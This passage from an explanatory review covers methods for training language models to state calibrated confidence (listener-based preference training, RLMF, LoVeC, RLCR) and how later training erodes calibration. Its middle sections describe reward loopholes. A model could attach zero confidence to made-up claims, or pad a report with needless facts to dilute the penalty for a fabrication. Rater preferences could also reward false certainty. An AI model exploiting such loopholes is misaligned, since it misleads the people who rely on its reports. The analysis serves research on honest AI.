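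3. The researchers rank the results. A right answer that the listener accepts ties for best with a wrong one that the listener rejects. A right answer that the listener rejects is worse, and a wrong one that the listener accepts is worst.
4. They train the first model on pairs of better and worse answers, using direct preference optimization.

Unlike in ordinary preference data, a convincing tone counts in an answer's favor only if the answer is right.

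Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then had five people judge the model's answers to 100 questions, excluding those whose answers the judges already knew. People accepted 32 wrong answers before training and 17 afterward, a drop of 47%. The number of right answers they accepted hardly changed (31 before and 30 after). With five judges and one small model, the exact percentage means little. The human test also didn't include a model trained only for correctness, so it can't show how much the listener contributed. In tests with a simulated listener, the listener-trained model ranked right answers above wrong ones 74% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained only for correctness.

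The trained model also declined more questions, 25.3% compared with 0.8%. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, but the share of informative ones fell from 99% to 90%. The model's answers could be rude when its stated confidence was high. It gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." when it answered, with 100% confidence, that the attack on Pearl Harbor took place in December.

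In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first train a model to put a confidence score on every sentence it writes. A second language model then rewrites the answer, replacing the scores with suitable hedges. Because the steps are separate, a company could change the wording for lawyers or engineers without retraining the first model.

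The scores aim to match the model's internal confidence, which the researchers estimate by asking the same question several times and measuring how consistent the answers are. The model also has to predict how well its scores will match. If an answer's scores match better than average, training multiplies the credit for that by 1 + *Z*, where

*Z* = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)².

Suppose the scores match in 80% of sentences. The multiplier is 1.99 if the model predicted 90%, and 1.64 if it predicted 20%. The researchers call the feedback metacognitive, and the method RLMF, because the model earns extra credit for predicting its own performance accurately.

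Liu and colleagues report that RLMF beats standard reinforcement learning by up to 63%. The figure is correct, but it comes from Qwen3-8B, which showed the larger gain of their two main models. On a scale where 1 means that stated and internal confidence match perfectly, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.51 after standard training and 0.83 after RLMF. Llama3.1-8B went from 0.77 to 0.84, a gain of 9%. Most of Qwen's gain was on unfamiliar tasks. Both versions of Qwen had trained on a single set of trivia questions, on which the score was 0.75 with standard training and 0.85 with RLMF. On the other nine tests, the averages were 0.48 and 0.83.

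A model can report its internal confidence accurately and still be wrong. A consistency check would catch a chatbot that gives three different titles for one dissertation. But an assistant that says "82% renewed" every time it is asked is consistent, so RLMF's main reward would favor stating the figure with full confidence. As smaller safeguards, RLMF also rewards correct answers and confidence that matches accuracy. Even so, the gap between Llama's internal confidence and its accuracy was larger after RLMF than after standard training, with a Brier score of 0.26 compared with 0.20. For Qwen, RLMF reduced the score from 0.26 to 0.19.

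People who compared the rewritten answers with those of an earlier method preferred the new hedges about 96% of the time, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Unlike LACIE's small test, this comparison did not measure whether the hedges helped people decide which answers to trust.

### Scoring a report claim by claim

The analyst writes a report, and a report can't be 80% likely to be right in the way that a trivia answer can. *LoVeC* therefore trains a model to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. Another model compares the sentence with reference material, and training rewards confidence that matches the result. On biographies, a model that had only imitated examples of such scores had a calibration error of 26 points. Two kinds of further training, using these rewards or matching preference data, cut the error to 11 and 6 points. The model had trained on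 other subjects, so what it learned transferred reasonably well.

The main reward penalizes a false claim only if the model is confident about it. A model could therefore fill a report with made-up claims, give each a confidence score of 0 and still earn a high reward. The researchers added a reward for informativeness and found that answers stayed about as long and as accurate as before, so their model didn't do this. Someone who skims a report, or copies a sentence without its confidence score, could still pass on a made-up claim.

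Averaging the penalty over sentences creates another loophole. Under the Brier score, an invented renewal rate stated with 90% confidence receives a penalty of 0.81. If the report's only other sentence is a solid fact stated with near certainty, the average penalty is about 0.41. With 19 such facts, it is about 0.04. An assistant could dilute the penalty for an important fabrication by adding facts that nobody needed. A company could give more weight to the claims a decision depends on, but someone would have to identify those claims.

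Some questions in the report will have no single right answer. For example, there may be several good explanations for why Portuguese customers left. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends calibration rewards to models that give several possible answers with a probability for each. A recommendation, such as closing the Lisbon office, may not be something that can be marked right or wrong. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines a text as calibrated if a reader can use it to make calibrated forecasts. Board members could read the report, forecast next year's Portuguese sales and later compare their forecasts with the results. That would test the report's description of the market, but not whether closing the office was wise.

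### Other tasks and later training

A company is unlikely to check enough of its own answers to train a model this way. At 15 minutes a check, 20,000 questions would take 5,000 hours. The developer would more likely train on public questions with known answers and assume that the model's stated confidence would be as accurate on questions about Portuguese renewals. On the six tests it hadn't been trained for, the RLCR-trained model still had a calibration error of 21 points. That is less than half the error of the model trained only for correctness, but too much for a manager to take "80%" literally, so the finished assistant would still need audits.

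Later training can also undo the gain. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that preference training made models overconfident in the probabilities they give to multiple-choice options, across different models and training methods. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which stated confidence sometimes stayed more accurate than those probabilities. But in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), training models on a new task generally made their stated confidence less accurate too, and in one case the Brier score rose by 14.7 points out of 100.

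A model's accuracy can stay high while its confidence becomes less reliable, so a developer who watches only accuracy won't notice. *Continual Calibration* (2026) tested ten methods for preserving accuracy through successive rounds of training, and all ten left a substantial gap in the reliability of the models' uncertainty estimates. Its remedy is to keep some examples from every earlier task and use them to reset the model's uncertainty threshold after each round. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that early versions of a model were better calibrated than later ones, and it uses the early version as an anchor during further training.

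Some kinds of training teach overconfidence directly. Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce studied one in which a model learns by imitating a copy of itself that has seen the solution. The copy is rightly certain, and the model learns to sound just as certain without having seen the solution. To fix this, they let the model attempt each question several times and replace the copied confidence with its actual success rate. If it succeeds in three of eight attempts, it learns to state about 38%. On tasks using software tools, this changed one small model's confidence from 31 points too high to 6 points too low.

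Workplace ratings could undo honesty training even if the developer used both at once. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an answer that claims certainty to the same answer stated with 60% confidence. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that preference gives the certain version 0.20 points more. If the answer is 60% likely to be right, RLCR gives the honest version 0.16 points more. A developer who simply added the two rewards would therefore train the model to claim certainty. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, honesty's advantage under RLCR is (1 − *p*)², so the raters' preference would outweigh it for any answer more than about 55% likely to be right. Doubling the RLCR reward would raise that threshold to about 68%. These figures assume that the model can only be honest or claim certainty, and that raters prefer certainty equally at every *p*.

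None of these studies trained a model for honesty and then trained it further on ratings from ordinary users, as the developer of a popular office assistant might. Some evidence supports the opposite order. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also applied their method to chat models that had already had instruction training. The chat version of Llama3-8B then ranked right answers above wrong ones 72% of the time, up from 59%, and declined 8.5% of questions. A developer could therefore put honesty training last and repeat it after each round of training on new ratings.
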